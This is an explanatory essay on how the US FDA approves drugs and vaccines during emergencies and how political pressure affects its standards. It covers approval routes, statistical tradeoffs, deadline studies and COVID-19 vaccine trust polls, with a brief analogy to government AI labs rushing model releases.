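# Political Pressure on Public Agencies to Approve Technology During Emergencies

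## How agencies approve technology in an emergency

In most countries a company may not sell a new drug or vaccine until a public agency has examined the evidence for it. In the United States that agency is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has approved drugs since 1938 and vaccines since 1972. When an epidemic, a war or a terrorist attack creates urgent demand for an unproven product, politicians, patients and armed forces press the agency to decide sooner, or on less proof, than it otherwise would.

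People who have studied this pressure disagree about its effects. Some, including Bate in *A Brief History of the US Drug Approval Process* (2023), think it corrects an agency that is too cautious. Others think it erodes the agency's standards and the public's trust. Experts in The Fulcrum's *FDA Changes Could Reshape Drug Approval and Safety* (2026) make this criticism of political interference. Still others think the outcome depends on the rules and offices that separate politicians from reviewers. The dispute also applies to artificial intelligence, because a government-run laboratory racing a rival state to build the most capable AI models would face the same pressure to release its models before testing was finished.

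### What the agency decides, and how it can be wrong

The FDA judges a product for the use stated on the label that its maker proposes. In 1938, after 105 Americans died from a sulfa drug that a company had mixed with a toxic solvent, Congress gave the agency the power to judge safety, but not effectiveness. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Weinberger v. Hynson, Wescott & Dunning, Inc* (1973) describes how the FDA told the maker of a drug called Lutrexin that its studies did not support its claims of effectiveness, then let the application take effect because it had no power to refuse on that ground. Congress added a test of effectiveness with the *Drug Amendments of 1962*. A company must now also supply "substantial evidence" that the drug works, which Congress defined as adequate and well-controlled studies from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that it has the effect claimed on the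 label.

An agency can err by approving a product that is useless or harmful, or by refusing or delaying one that would have helped. For more than half a century, the FDA generally asked for two successful trials of each drug. Eyewire's *FDA officially shifts to one trial standard for new drug approvals* attributes this practice to the risk that a single trial can succeed by chance.

Suppose companies bring 1,000 drugs to final trials, and 100 of them work. Each trial detects a working drug 90 per cent of the time and passes a useless one by chance 2.5 per cent of the time, the conventional limit. If the agency requires one successful trial, it approves 90 good drugs and about 22 useless ones, so about a fifth of the approved drugs don't work. If it requires two, it approves 81 good drugs and, on average, fewer than one useless one. The second trial keeps about 22 useless drugs from patients,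 but it also deprives them of nine good ones and delays the other 81.

The harm from approving a dangerous drug is easier to see than the harm from delaying a useful one, because nobody can identify the particular patients who died waiting for a drug still under review. Thalidomide, a sedative that doctors gave to pregnant women, caused about 8,000 birth defects in Europe. In the United States, FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey refused to approve it, and 17 American babies were harmed through experimental use. Bate concludes that an official may face criticism for delaying a drug, but that approving another thalidomide would end the official's career.

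When a disease is killing people every week and has no other treatment, delaying approval does more harm, which strengthens the case for approving a risky drug. But a mistaken approval also does more harm if the product is a vaccine for millions of healthy people. An emergency therefore does not by itself settle how much evidence an agency should require.

### The ordinary path

A company first tests a product in the laboratory, usually on animals, and reports the results to the FDA before giving it to anyone. Phase 1 trials look for a tolerable dose in a few dozen volunteers. Phase 2 trials look for signs of benefit in perhaps a few hundred patients. Phase 3 trials compare the product with a placebo or an existing treatment, normally assigning people at random, and often enrol thousands. Until approval the product is "investigational", and doctors may normally give it only with informed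 consent. In 1962 Congress allowed investigators to forgo consent if they thought seeking it was not feasible or was against the patient's interests. This exception later had significant consequences for soldiers.

The company then files full reports of its studies. Under the 1962 law, the agency has 180 days, or longer if both sides agree, to approve the application or offer the company a hearing. Career staff, who are permanent civil servants, review the data. For a drug with a new active ingredient, the agency must also either take the application to an advisory committee of outside experts, who debate and vote in public, or explain in its decision letter why it did not. This requirement appears in the notes to the U.S. Code's *New drugs*. The agency does not have to follow the committee's vote.

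A successful application ends in a licence, or full approval. The scientists who review the application do not hold the legal power to grant it. Congress gave that power to the Secretary of Health and Human Services, a member of the president's cabinet, and the Secretary has delegated it to the FDA. The FDA's commissioner is also a political appointee. The scientists' say in the decision therefore rests largely on delegation and custom.

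### Four routes to a new product

American patients can legally get a new drug in four ways, and licensing is the slowest. The other three are faster because each relaxes the evidence requirements in a different way.

| Route | Legal test | Who decides | What must follow | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence (full approval) | Adequate tests show safety; substantial evidence shows effectiveness | FDA | The company keeps records and reports problems; the FDA can withdraw approval | 1938 Act for safety, 1962 amendments for effectiveness |
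| Accelerated approval | Substantial evidence of an effect on a measure "reasonably likely" to predict benefit, in a serious disease | FDA | Usually a confirmatory trial, with faster withdrawal if it fails | FDA rule of 1992; statute of 2012, tightened in 2022 |
| Emergency use authorization (EUA) | Reasonable to believe the product may be effective; benefits outweigh risks; no adequate approved alternative is available | Health secretary declares, then the FDA commissioner authorizes | Information for recipients, a right to refuse, reports of side effects | Project BioShield Act of 2004 |
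| Expanded access | For one patient: no satisfactory alternative, a risk no greater than the disease's, and enough evidence for the case | Physician, manufacturer and FDA must all agree | The product stays investigational and its trials go on | FDA rule of 1987; statute of 1997 |

Accelerated approval, which the FDA created in response to the AIDS epidemic, depends on a surrogate endpoint, a laboratory or other measure that stands in for what patients care about. Slides from the National Academies give blood pressure as a surrogate known to predict stroke, and the clearing of amyloid plaque from the brain in Alzheimer's disease as one only reasonably likely to predict benefit. Under the U.S. Code's *Expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases or conditions*, the usual standard of evidence still applies, so the drug must have a demonstrated effect on the surrogate.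 The agency takes the link between the surrogate and the patient's health partly on trust, and the USC Schaeffer Center (2025) traces several contentious approvals to disagreement over that link.

Congress tightened the rules for accelerated approval in December 2022. The FDA must now set the terms of any required confirmatory trial by the day it approves the drug, and may require the trial to be under way before approval. Jacqueline Corrigan-Curay, an FDA official, told a conference that before the change the agency could not refuse a drug that met every other criterion merely because the trial was unfinished, according to the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS). The faster withdrawal procedure still includes notice, a meeting, a written appeal, public comment, and a review by an advisory committee if the company asks and no such committee has yet advised on the matter.

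An emergency use authorization (EUA) requires two decisions. The health secretary first declares that circumstances justify emergency authorizations. The U.S. Code's *Authorization for medical products for use in emergencies* allows the declaration to rest on a domestic, military or public health emergency, a significant potential for one, or a material threat to national security, so the secretary can act before anyone falls ill. The FDA commissioner then consults the heads of the main federal health agencies, if time allows, and judges the product on all the available evidence, including controlled trials "if available". In its guidance, *Emergency Use Authorization of Medical Products and Related Authorities* (2017), the FDA says this is a lower level of evidence than approval requires, and that it expects to issue an EUA within hours or days if it has seen the data beforehand.

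The FDA warns companies that an emergency use authorization (EUA) is no long-term substitute for a licence. The authorization lapses when the emergency declaration ends, and if it lasts more than a year, the agency must tell the company in writing what is preventing approval. In return, Congress gave officials wide latitude by committing EUA decisions to "agency discretion", wording that leaves courts little room to review them. A company that is refused a licence, by contrast, can go to a federal appeals court.

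The lower test is a minimum, and the FDA can ask for more. Parasidis, Berman and Zettler (2021) counted more than 400 EUAs for COVID-19 between February 2020 and early March 2021. These covered ventilators, viral tests, drugs and vaccines, with varying kinds of evidence, all under the same few words of statute. The agency therefore chooses how much proof to demand for each product, and outsiders can try to influence that choice. The FDA first used the power in 2005, for the armed forces' anthrax vaccine, and the power remains in use. In August 2025 the health secretary opened the way to EUAs against New World screwworm, a flesh-eating parasite, according to the FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization* page.

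Expanded access lets patients who cannot get into a trial receive an unapproved drug. For a single patient, the U.S. Code requires a physician to find that the person has no satisfactory alternative and that the drug is probably no riskier than the disease. The FDA must find enough evidence to support the use in that case and determine that supplying the drug will not interfere with the trials needed for approval. Larger groups can receive a drug under a treatment protocol, and the U.S. Code's *Expanded access to unapproved therapies and diagnostics* sets a separate test for those protocols. The manufacturer can always refuse. The Congressional Research Service's *Expanded Access and Right to Try* also describes the Right to Try Act of 2017, which lets some patients request a drug directly from the manufacturer without the FDA's permission.

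### How pressure reaches an agency

Appointing and dismissing an agency's leaders is the most direct form of political pressure. Marty Makary resigned as FDA commissioner in May 2026, and in November the White House withdrew its nominee to succeed him. On 30 November the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., announced that Sara Brenner would become acting commissioner. Some analysts now expect no permanent head for the rest of President Trump's term (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*). Brenner replaces Kyle Diamantas, another acting commissioner, whose resignation took effect on 4 December (Bascom and Cooper, 2026, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*). The Senate does not vote on acting commissioners, so they are poorly placed to refuse their superiors' requests.

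Funding puts slower pressure on an agency. The FDA depends partly on drug company fees, under legislation that Congress must renew every few years. According to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*, the November 2026 elections could affect both that renewal and congressional oversight. Funding and policy also affect staffing. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) described the agency as still short-handed after a mass departure of staff the year before. Staff cuts can make reviews late or careless.

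A president can also announce a date for a product before the reviewers have finished, which turns an ordinary delay into a public failure. An official can telephone the commissioner, and the public may never hear of it. Patients have less private access to officials and have protested in public. By 1987, Bate writes, AIDS activists were holding daily sit-ins outside FDA headquarters. Companies can sue, but the 1962 law lets only the applicant appeal, and only against a refusal or a withdrawal, so someone who thinks an approval was wrong has to find another legal ground to challenge it.

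Competition with other countries puts pressure on agencies even when those countries do nothing to influence them. From the 1970s to the 1990s, Americans complained of a "drug lag" behind other countries. In June 2026 the health department launched Operation TrialBlazer, a programme to speed up clinical research, with the stated aim of restoring American leadership in trials, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026).

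Political pressure can also affect outside advisers. In July 2026, an FDA panel narrowly backed wider use of four peptides, which are short protein-like molecules. In *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*, Fidler (2026) noted the lack of substantive evidence that they were safe or useful and called the vote a victory for Kennedy's agenda.

### Holding and bending a standard

An agency holds a standard when it requires the evidence and steps it set before the pressure began. It bends the standard when it accepts less evidence, skips a step, or announces the result before the review ends. An agency can work fast and still hold its standard, since reviewers can drop other work or read results as they arrive. It can also hold its standard while issuing an emergency use authorization (EUA) in a real emergency, if the product meets the EUA test. An agency that authorizes a product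 that fails the test has bent the standard, however low the test was. Whether an agency held or bent a standard is separate from whether the standard was good, since following a bad rule can cause deaths.

Governments may also change the standard itself. When an agency does this openly, it publishes the new rule, gives reasons, hears objections and applies the rule to everybody. If it instead makes a quiet exception, it keeps the written rule but holds one favoured product to a lower standard. Other companies then cannot tell what the agency will require of them, and critics have no text to dispute.

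The FDA's recent move from two trials to one contains some of both. On 18 February 2026 Makary and Vinay Prasad, then head of the FDA's vaccine and biologics centre, announced in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that one trial would be the default. In *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, Al-Faruque (2026) reported that former senior officials objected to how the two had developed and announced the policy. The announcement was public, but agencies do not normally set their expectations through a journal article.

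In June the FDA issued draft guidance covering much the same ground and invited comments until 22 September. FDA guidance is not legally binding, and the draft does not change the statute, which already lets the agency accept one good trial with confirmatory evidence. Arnold & Porter thinks the FDA may now have to justify asking for a second trial, whereas companies previously had to justify running only one. Companies and critics now had a full text to respond to, including a warning that the usual statistical threshold may be too lax for a drug that seemed unlikely to work in the first place. Policies published only in journals proved easier to drop. In July Diamantas, by then acting commissioner, retreated from some of them, according to RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary's policies issued in journal articles*.

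## The case that political pressure corrects excessive caution

Many economists who study drug approval think the FDA decides too slowly without outside pressure, though they don't usually blame lazy or foolish officials. The blogger Scott Alexander, in a passage reprinted in Econlib's *Scott Alexander on the FDA*, says reviewers do their best in a job where one bad approval brings demands that they be punished, but nobody objects no matter how many good drugs they delay. On this view, pressure from patients, politicians and the press is useful because it gives the officials responsible a reason to avoid delay.

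### Who gets the blame

In *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs*, on their website FDAReview.org, the economists Daniel Klein and Alexander Tabarrok imagine a boy in Saginaw, Michigan, who dies from the side effects of a new drug. Television crews film him in hospital, reporters interview his parents, and the public censures the officials who approved the drug. If the same boy dies of a disease that an unapproved drug would have cured, his parents and doctors probably never learn that the drug exists, and nobody blames the agency. In FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), Tabarrok says that such patients lie in an "invisible graveyard".

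Klein and Tabarrok support this with the recollections of Henry Miller, who worked at the FDA from 1979 to 1994. In the early 1980s, Miller led the team reviewing genetically engineered human insulin. The team was ready to recommend approval after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. Miller's supervisor agreed that the data were compelling but refused to sign. "If anything goes wrong," he said, "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly." This is one man's memory of one remark, but it directly shows an official withholding approval for fear of blame.

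Tabarrok adds that mistaken approvals tend to be discovered, while mistaken refusals do not. Doctors and companies keep monitoring a drug after it goes on sale, and sometimes run more trials, so they discover its harms. A rejected drug usually produces no further data. Klein and Tabarrok name AIDS patients as a rare case of sick people organised well enough to make officials face consequences for withholding a drug. If they are right, an agency shielded from all such pressure would have reason to fear only mistaken approvals.

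### Counting the cost of delay

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman published what *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020) calls the first serious cost-benefit study of the FDA. He examined the effectiveness test that Congress added in 1962. According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), he found that the law and its enforcement halved the number of new drugs each year and doubled the cost of developing one, but did not reduce the incidence of ineffective drugs. That incidence should have fallen if the law had screened out mainly useless products, and Peltzman concluded that patients had lost good drugs too. He put the net cost in preventable sickness and death at $300 million to $400 million a year.

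Others made the same case by citing the US "drug lag" behind Europe. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports that approvals of innovative drugs fell from about 50 a year in 1955–60 to 17 a year in 1965–70. The economist Dale Gieringer, whom FDAReview.org cites in *Quotations*, estimated that FDA delay caused 21,000 to 120,000 deaths a decade. He also estimated that the FDA prevented 5,000 to 10,000 casualties a decade by being stricter than foreign regulators. Gieringer warned that the data were uncertain, but his lowest estimate of deaths from delay is still about twice his highest estimate of casualties prevented.

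The weak point in these studies is the comparison. In *Reputation and Firm Project Abandonment in Regulatory Equilibrium*, the political scientist and FDA historian Daniel Carpenter argues that most claims that regulation deters new drugs lack a sound account of what would have happened without it. Thalidomide, for example, might have made companies and doctors warier after 1962 even if Congress had not acted.

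The lag itself has also disappeared. A former FDA employee, writing in Asterisk, reports that in recent years the agency has reviewed drugs faster than any other regulator, largely because company fees have paid for more staff. Klein and Tabarrok agree that the fees reduced delays without raising the rate at which the FDA later withdrew drugs. Much of the current dispute is therefore about how much proof the agency should demand.

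### The best false-positive rate

Drug trials conventionally limit the false-positive rate, the chance that a useless drug passes, to 2.5 per cent whatever the disease. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) asked what limit would do patients the least harm. They used a Bayesian method that Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) had set out in a working paper of the same name. It starts from an assumed probability that the drug works, here 50 per cent.

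They considered a trial with two equal groups of patients, and assumed that a drug either works or has side effects and no benefit. They measured harm per patient on a scale from 0, full health, to 1, death. They set the harm of approving a useless drug at 0.07, an estimate of the harm from medical treatment in general. The harm of refusing a good drug was the severity of the disease, which they calculated from American deaths and disability in 2010 as 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. They also counted the harm done while a trial runs, since volunteers may be taking a useless drug and each extra volunteer delays a good one for everyone else.

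They then chose the trial size and the pass mark that together gave the lowest expected harm. A trial's result reduces to a score that averages zero for a useless drug and some positive number *d* for a working one. The best pass mark is

*z* = *d*/2 − ln(*r*)/*d*

where *r* is the harm of refusing a good drug divided by the harm of approving a useless one, multiplied by the odds that the drug works. If the two harms are equal and the odds are even, *r* is 1, its logarithm is zero, and the pass mark falls halfway between the two averages. A deadlier disease raises *r* and lowers the mark. For pancreatic cancer *r* is about 10 and *d* about 2.8, so the pass mark is about 0.6, against the usual 1.96. A useless drug would reach 0.6 by luck about 28 per cent of the time.

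| Disease | Severity | Patients in each group | Best false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2,087 | 2.8% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 2,387 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% |

These figures come from the 2015 paper. The 2019 version gives ranges of 23.9 to 27.8 per cent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 per cent for prostate cancer. Of the 25 diseases in the 2015 paper, 20 had a best rate above 2.5 per cent, though for nine of those it was 5 per cent or less. The other five, all common, needed a stricter limit. The best rate for HIV/AIDS is close to the conventional 2.5 per cent because the severity figure reflects the treatments available by 2010.

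Advocates have drawn a broader conclusion. In a blog post, the economist John Cochrane (2021) quotes Alexander's reading of the paper, that the FDA is overall "still much too conservative". Montazerhodjat and Lo themselves call it "uninformed and vacuous" to criticise a regulator in either direction without specifying the burden of the disease. But the comparison with 2.5 per cent understates the FDA's strictness in one respect. Under its old two-trial practice, a useless drug would pass only about once in 1,600 attempts, a far stricter standard than even the best rate for prostate cancer.

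The best false-positive rate also depends heavily on the starting probability that the drug works. If that probability is 60 per cent instead of 50 for a pancreatic cancer drug, the best rate rises to 51 per cent. If it is only 10 per cent and the trial stays the same size, the best rate is about 8 per cent. In an emergency, the officials and companies who most want a product have a strong incentive to supply an optimistic probability.

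The FDA issued draft guidance in January 2026 on using Bayesian methods to judge whether a drug works. A commentary on a Columbia University statistics blog, *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), points out that the first design approach in the guidance is to calibrate the trial to the false-positive rate.

### A worked example: a vaccine in an epidemic

In May 2020, Chaudhuri, Lo and colleagues applied the same reasoning to COVID-19 in *Bayesian Adaptive Clinical Trials for Anti-Infective Therapeutics during Epidemic Outbreaks*. Assuming that each infected person infected two others and that 0.1 per cent of the population had the virus at the start, they found that the best false-positive rate to allow was 7.1 per cent for a treatment and 13.6 per cent for a vaccine. The limit was looser for vaccines because they had succeeded more often in the past. With a tenth as many people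 infected at the start, the rates fell to 1.2 and 2.3 per cent, since there was more time to test. The only harm the model counted from a useless vaccine was the false sense of safety it gave people, and it left out side effects.

Suppose a disease kills 2,000 people a day in a country of 300 million. A company has a one-dose vaccine, and a trial will show in 30 days whether it works. The agency thinks the probability that it works is *p*. If it works, it fully protects everyone who takes it. If it fails, it protects nobody and kills one recipient in 5,000, which is a harsh assumption. The factory can supply 500,000 people a day, so 15 million could be vaccinated before the trial ends. The government offers the vaccine first to the people at highest risk, who account for 40 per cent of the deaths.

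Because doses arrive steadily, authorizing the vaccine today protects on average half of this group over the 30 days. If the vaccine works, that prevents 2,000 × 30 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 12,000 deaths. The advantage ends on day 30, because a government that waits can stockpile the doses and give them all out then. If the vaccine fails, authorizing it today kills 15 million ÷ 5,000 = 3,000 people. Early authorization saves lives on average when

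12,000*p* > 3,000(1 − *p*)

which means when *p* is above 20 per cent. At even odds, waiting costs an expected 4,500 lives in a month, and nobody could name one of the victims.

Limited supply strengthens the case for speed here. If the country could vaccinate everyone on the first day, a good vaccine would prevent 60,000 deaths and a bad one would cause 60,000, so *p* would have to exceed 50 per cent. Rationing cuts the possible benefit to a fifth but the possible harm to a twentieth, because the doses go to those with the most to gain.

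### When early approval stops the trial

The calculation assumes that the trial finishes whether or not the vaccine is authorized early. It may not, because volunteers who might be on placebo have good reason to leave once they can get the vaccine. If authorization ends the trial and doctors then need 180 days to notice that the vaccine is a failure, 90 million people will have taken it by then and 18,000 of them will have died. The benefit of acting early is still 12,000 lives, so *p* must now exceed 18,000 ÷ 30,000, or 60 per cent. In this example, whether the trial continues after authorization therefore matters more than any plausible dispute about the death rate.

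Epidemics also leave little time to gather evidence. The FDA's *Impact Story* describes a trial of Ebola treatments that could not reach firm conclusions because the outbreak declined, leaving too few new patients to enrol.

Tabarrok answers that testing continues after approval. This testing works best for a drug with distinctive side effects, and less well for one that does nothing, because doctors may credit the drug with differences between the people who choose to take it and those who don't. Chaudhuri and colleagues acknowledge that withdrawing an approved drug is difficult and disruptive. They propose a temporary licence that would cover a defined group of patients, require regular reports to the regulator, and expire after one or two years unless the accumulated data justified a full licence.

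A looser limit would also change which drugs companies bring forward. Tabarrok expects cheaper trials to produce more new drugs, and counts the loss of those drugs as a further harm of caution. *Towards More Flexible False Positive Control in Phase III Randomized Clinical Trials* (2019) raises the possibility that companies would change the mix of drugs they test in response. If they sent in weaker candidates, the starting probability would fall and the calculated limit would become stricter again. Insurers, lawsuits and the cost of a large trial discourage companies from testing weak candidates.

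### Reputation as a reason for caution

Carpenter explains the FDA's caution without treating it as a failing. *Reputation and Power* (2010) argues that the agency's power comes mainly from its reputation for competence and vigilance. It needs the respect of Congress, companies, scientists and the public to regulate a powerful industry. Carpenter told the Harvard Gazette (*Prying the lid off the FDA*, 2002) that the agency is slow to approve drugs because it fears "visible mistakes". Such mistakes can damage its reputation. Asterisk reports that the share of Americans who thought the FDA did a good or excellent job of ensuring that drugs were safe and effective fell from 61 per cent in 2000 to 36 per cent by 2006, after the agency had been slow to act on evidence that the painkiller Vioxx caused heart attacks.

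Waiting can also be sensible. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter 2004) models approval as a decision about when to stop learning. Each month of review teaches the agency more about the product, while political pressure makes another month of review harder on the agency. An agency that finds approval hard to reverse has good reason to wait longer, even if its officials don't fear for their careers.

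In *Drug Kingpin*, a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, Miller finds it less useful on what motivates regulators, and gives more weight to self-interest and the unequal penalties for the two mistakes. But the penalties may be less unequal than he and Tabarrok suppose. Carpenter told Harvard Magazine (*Prescription for Error?*, 2008) that investors, financial analysts and patient groups start to weigh in when the FDA nears a deadline, so lateness also hurts the agency's reputation.

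Evidence on review times suggests that outside pressure speeds up reviews, but more for some diseases than others. Carpenter found that the FDA reviewed drugs faster when the disease had more media coverage and when the richest organisation representing its patients was wealthier. Changes in the party or ideology of presidents and congressional majorities made no apparent difference. He argued that asthma drugs waited longer than arthritis drugs because people with asthma tended to be younger and poorer and had less political influence. Under the analysis by Isakov and colleagues, drugs for the most severe diseases would instead get the most leeway, whether or not the patients had a lobby.

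## The case that political pressure erodes standards and trust

Unless an agency hires more reviewers, it can speed up a review only by cutting some of the work. Critics of political pressure think agencies usually cut the search for rare harms. They also argue that an agency that makes one exception will struggle to refuse the next applicant, and that people will turn down even a good vaccine if they think politicians forced its approval.

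### Harms that take time to find

A vaccine that seriously harms one recipient in 10,000 would probably look safe in a trial that gave it to 3,000 people, because the chance of seeing at least one case is only 26 per cent. With 30,000 recipients the chance rises to 95 per cent, but reviewers would still have to distinguish about three cases from the illnesses people get anyway. A trial that stops after two months will also miss any harm that takes six months to appear. Pressure to run a smaller or shorter trial therefore mainly limits what the agency can learn about rare and slow harms, since a large benefit often shows up in far fewer patients.

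Some harms come to light late, however carefully regulators review a drug. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a review of treatments for acute injury, reports that half of all new black-box warnings, the most serious kind on a US drug label, come more than seven years after a drug's launch. Drugs from accelerated pathways are 3.5 times as likely to get one. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers the 52 new cancer drugs that the FDA approved through accelerated approval from 2011 to 2020. The agency later took safety action on 36 of them, typically by adding a warning, and two left the market for safety reasons. By comparison, about a third of all new drugs approved from 2001 to 2010 needed significant safety action, but cancer drugs are more toxic than most, and the two counts may not cover the same kinds of warning.

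Patients may also gain enough from a faster review to justify the extra warnings. The FDA gives a shorter "priority" review to drugs that promise a significant improvement over existing treatments. According to *Special FDA designations for drug development*, these drugs were twice as likely as others to need label changes after approval. They also gave patients a median health gain equal to about 64 days of full health, compared with less than three days for drugs under standard review.

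### Deadlines and later safety problems

The most detailed statistical evidence on hurried reviews concerns deadlines. In 1992 Congress let the FDA collect fees from drug companies and in return held it to time limits of six months for priority drugs and 12 months, later 10, for the rest. The FDA had to meet the limit for nine drugs in ten or risk losing tens of millions of dollars in staff funding. Once a deadline had passed, the agency had much less reason to hurry.

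Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 on safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline, and FDA officials disputed their paper. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues returned to the question in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), with data from a longer period. They used 1,034 new drugs approved between 1950 and 2008 to estimate, for each month of review, the chance that the FDA would approve a drug still waiting. For priority drugs under the six-month limit, that chance was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and about 12 times as high as in the eighth. Before the limit existed, approval was less likely in the sixth month than in the fourth or eighth.

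They then followed 337 drugs approved after 1992 and compared those approved in the two months before a deadline with all the others. They adjusted for the disease, the year of submission, priority status, the number of earlier drugs for the same disease and the company's experience. The ranges below are calculated from the standard errors they reported.

| What happened after approval | Odds ratio, just before deadline against other times | Approximate 95% range |
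|---|---|---|
| New black-box warning | 3.27 | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.92 | 1.5 to 32 |
| Maker dropped a dosage form | 1.54 | 0.8 to 2.9 |

An odds ratio of 6.92 means that if 2 per cent of the other drugs were withdrawn for safety reasons, about 12 per cent of those approved just before a deadline would be. Because withdrawals are rare, the true ratio could be anywhere from modest to very large. Drugs approved just before a deadline also had about 1.7 times as many safety alerts as the others.

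Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the damage happens in the last weeks of a review, when the agency consults its outside advisers and settles the wording of the label. Drugs reviewed under deadlines were less likely to go before an advisory committee. In 2003 the health department's inspector general surveyed FDA staff, who reported too little time to review and debate applications. Their concerns centred on the final stage, and the inspector general described a "rush to finalize drug labels". The survey supports this explanation, but it recorded staff opinions about deadlines and did not measure whether their decisions got worse or ask about interference by politicians in particular cases.

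The harm may be large, since each safety withdrawal was associated with nearly 30,000 additional reports of deaths among people taking the drug. Carpenter and colleagues call such figures only suggestive, because doctors and manufacturers report suspected cases, many cases go unreported, and a report doesn't prove that the drug caused the death.

Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli rejected the 2012 result in *Time Enough for Safety*. Nardinelli, an FDA economist, had also criticised the 2008 paper. The three said the data contained several clear errors and the analysis left out obvious confounding variables. After they cleaned the data and added those variables, the link between time limits and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Because there were so few withdrawals, correcting a handful of records can change the result.

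Even with perfect data, the same pattern could arise because some drugs are harder to judge. Such drugs take longer to review, so they would collect near the deadline whether or not it made reviewers careless, and they might well have caused trouble after a review of any length. Carpenter and colleagues partly answered this by comparing the drugs with others approved at the same stage of review before deadlines existed, and the result held. They also matched drugs on a range of measured traits, but no statistical adjustment can capture doubts that only the reviewers had. They left out drugs that the FDA refused, and they accept that deadlines may have done more good than harm overall.

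Informal deadlines give some further evidence. A research brief from the Cato Institute (2021) examined drugs approved near the end of a month or year and concluded that agencies had screened them less strictly. It estimated the implied loss at roughly $1.2 billion to $8 billion a year. The end of a month falls at a different point in each drug's review, so it is less obvious that harder cases explain the pattern. The brief suggests spreading approvals more evenly, or giving some drugs from busy periods a second review before final approval. Because no law created these deadlines, the findings are evidence of the effect of hurry more than of politics.

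A legal deadline is a mild kind of political pressure. It is public, it applies to every company, and the agency can meet it by saying no. A president who wants a particular vaccine by a particular day gives reviewers much less discretion. This would probably do more damage than a routine deadline, but the deadline studies did not test it.

### How an exception becomes a rule

The argument about precedent depends more on reasoning than on statistics. When an agency approves one drug on thin evidence, other companies learn what it will accept. The maker of a similar drug can ask for the same treatment, and the agency must then justify any refusal. Reviewers who objected the first time may not bother to object again.

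In 2020, when the FDA was considering emergency use authorization (EUA) for COVID-19 vaccines, some experts feared it would lower standards. The history *COVID-19 vaccines* quotes Ashish Jha, later the Biden administration's COVID-19 coordinator, who objected when the FDA's commissioner suggested authorizing a vaccine if its benefits outweighed its risks. Jha thought that test might suit drugs for sick people, but that vaccines need "a higher bar" because they go to healthy people. The vaccine scientist Peter Hotez called the EUA route "a substandard or lesser review". But the FDA's first EUA had also been for a vaccine, and the agency could still ask for more than the legal minimum.

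People who press for exceptions sometimes come to regret them. Carpenter and colleagues quote an AIDS advocate who lamented that, in the campaign for faster approvals, activists and regulators had together "unleash[ed] drugs with well-documented toxicities onto the market" without anyone obtaining rigorous data on whether the drugs worked.

### Would people refuse a vaccine they thought was rushed?

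Before the US presidential election of November 2020, President Trump suggested that a COVID-19 vaccine could be ready within months. KFF, a health research organisation, surveyed 1,199 adults between 28 August and 3 September (*Poll*, 2020). Sixty-two per cent worried that pressure from the Trump administration would lead the FDA to rush a vaccine without making sure it was safe and effective. The share was 85 per cent among Democrats and 35 per cent among Republicans. Fifty-four per cent said they would not want a free vaccine if the agency approved it before election day.

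Fear of political pressure can't explain all of that reluctance. Republicans were the least worried about pressure and the most likely to refuse the vaccine, at 60 per cent, while half of Democrats said they would take it. In the same poll, trust in the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main federal public health agency, had fallen 16 percentage points since April, most among Republicans.

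Other surveys from the same autumn had similar results. According to *COVID-19 vaccines*, the Pew Research Center found in September that 78 per cent of respondents saw more risk in moving too fast than too slowly. In *Does Policy Uncertainty Boost Vaccine Hesitancy?*, Carpenter (2024) compared two large surveys with daily changes in news coverage and social media use. Vaccine hesitancy spiked from late August to early October 2020, and all the plausible triggers Carpenter identified involved the FDA and electoral politics.

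An experiment can separate causes of distrust in a way a poll cannot, by varying one detail at random and holding the rest constant. Kreps, Prasad and colleagues (2020) ran such an experiment with 1,971 American adults in July 2020, reported in *Factors Associated With US Adults' Likelihood of Accepting COVID-19 Vaccination*. Each person saw five pairs of hypothetical vaccines and chose one from each pair, or neither. The researchers randomly varied the vaccines' effectiveness, side effects, origin and endorsers, and whether they had an emergency use authorization (EUA) or full approval.

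Emergency use authorization lowered the chance that people would choose a vaccine by 3 percentage points, compared with full approval. Raising a vaccine's efficacy from 50 to 90 per cent increased that chance by 16 points, and replacing a recommendation from Trump with one from the CDC increased it by 9. On this evidence, people cared about the type of approval, but much less than about how well the vaccine worked.

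*Public attitudes toward COVID-19 vaccination* (Kreps, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2021) reported a larger effect in a second experiment, run before the election. Each of 1,096 adults saw seven imaginary vaccines, and an EUA reduced willingness to take a vaccine by 7 points overall and by 11 points among people who thought vaccines in general were extremely safe. The researchers suggested that the Trump administration's promises of a very fast rollout may have made people warier of an EUA. But the two experiments described different vaccine features, so the difference between 3 and 7 points may have other causes. Neither experiment tested political interference directly, and people may dislike an EUA simply because it requires less proof.

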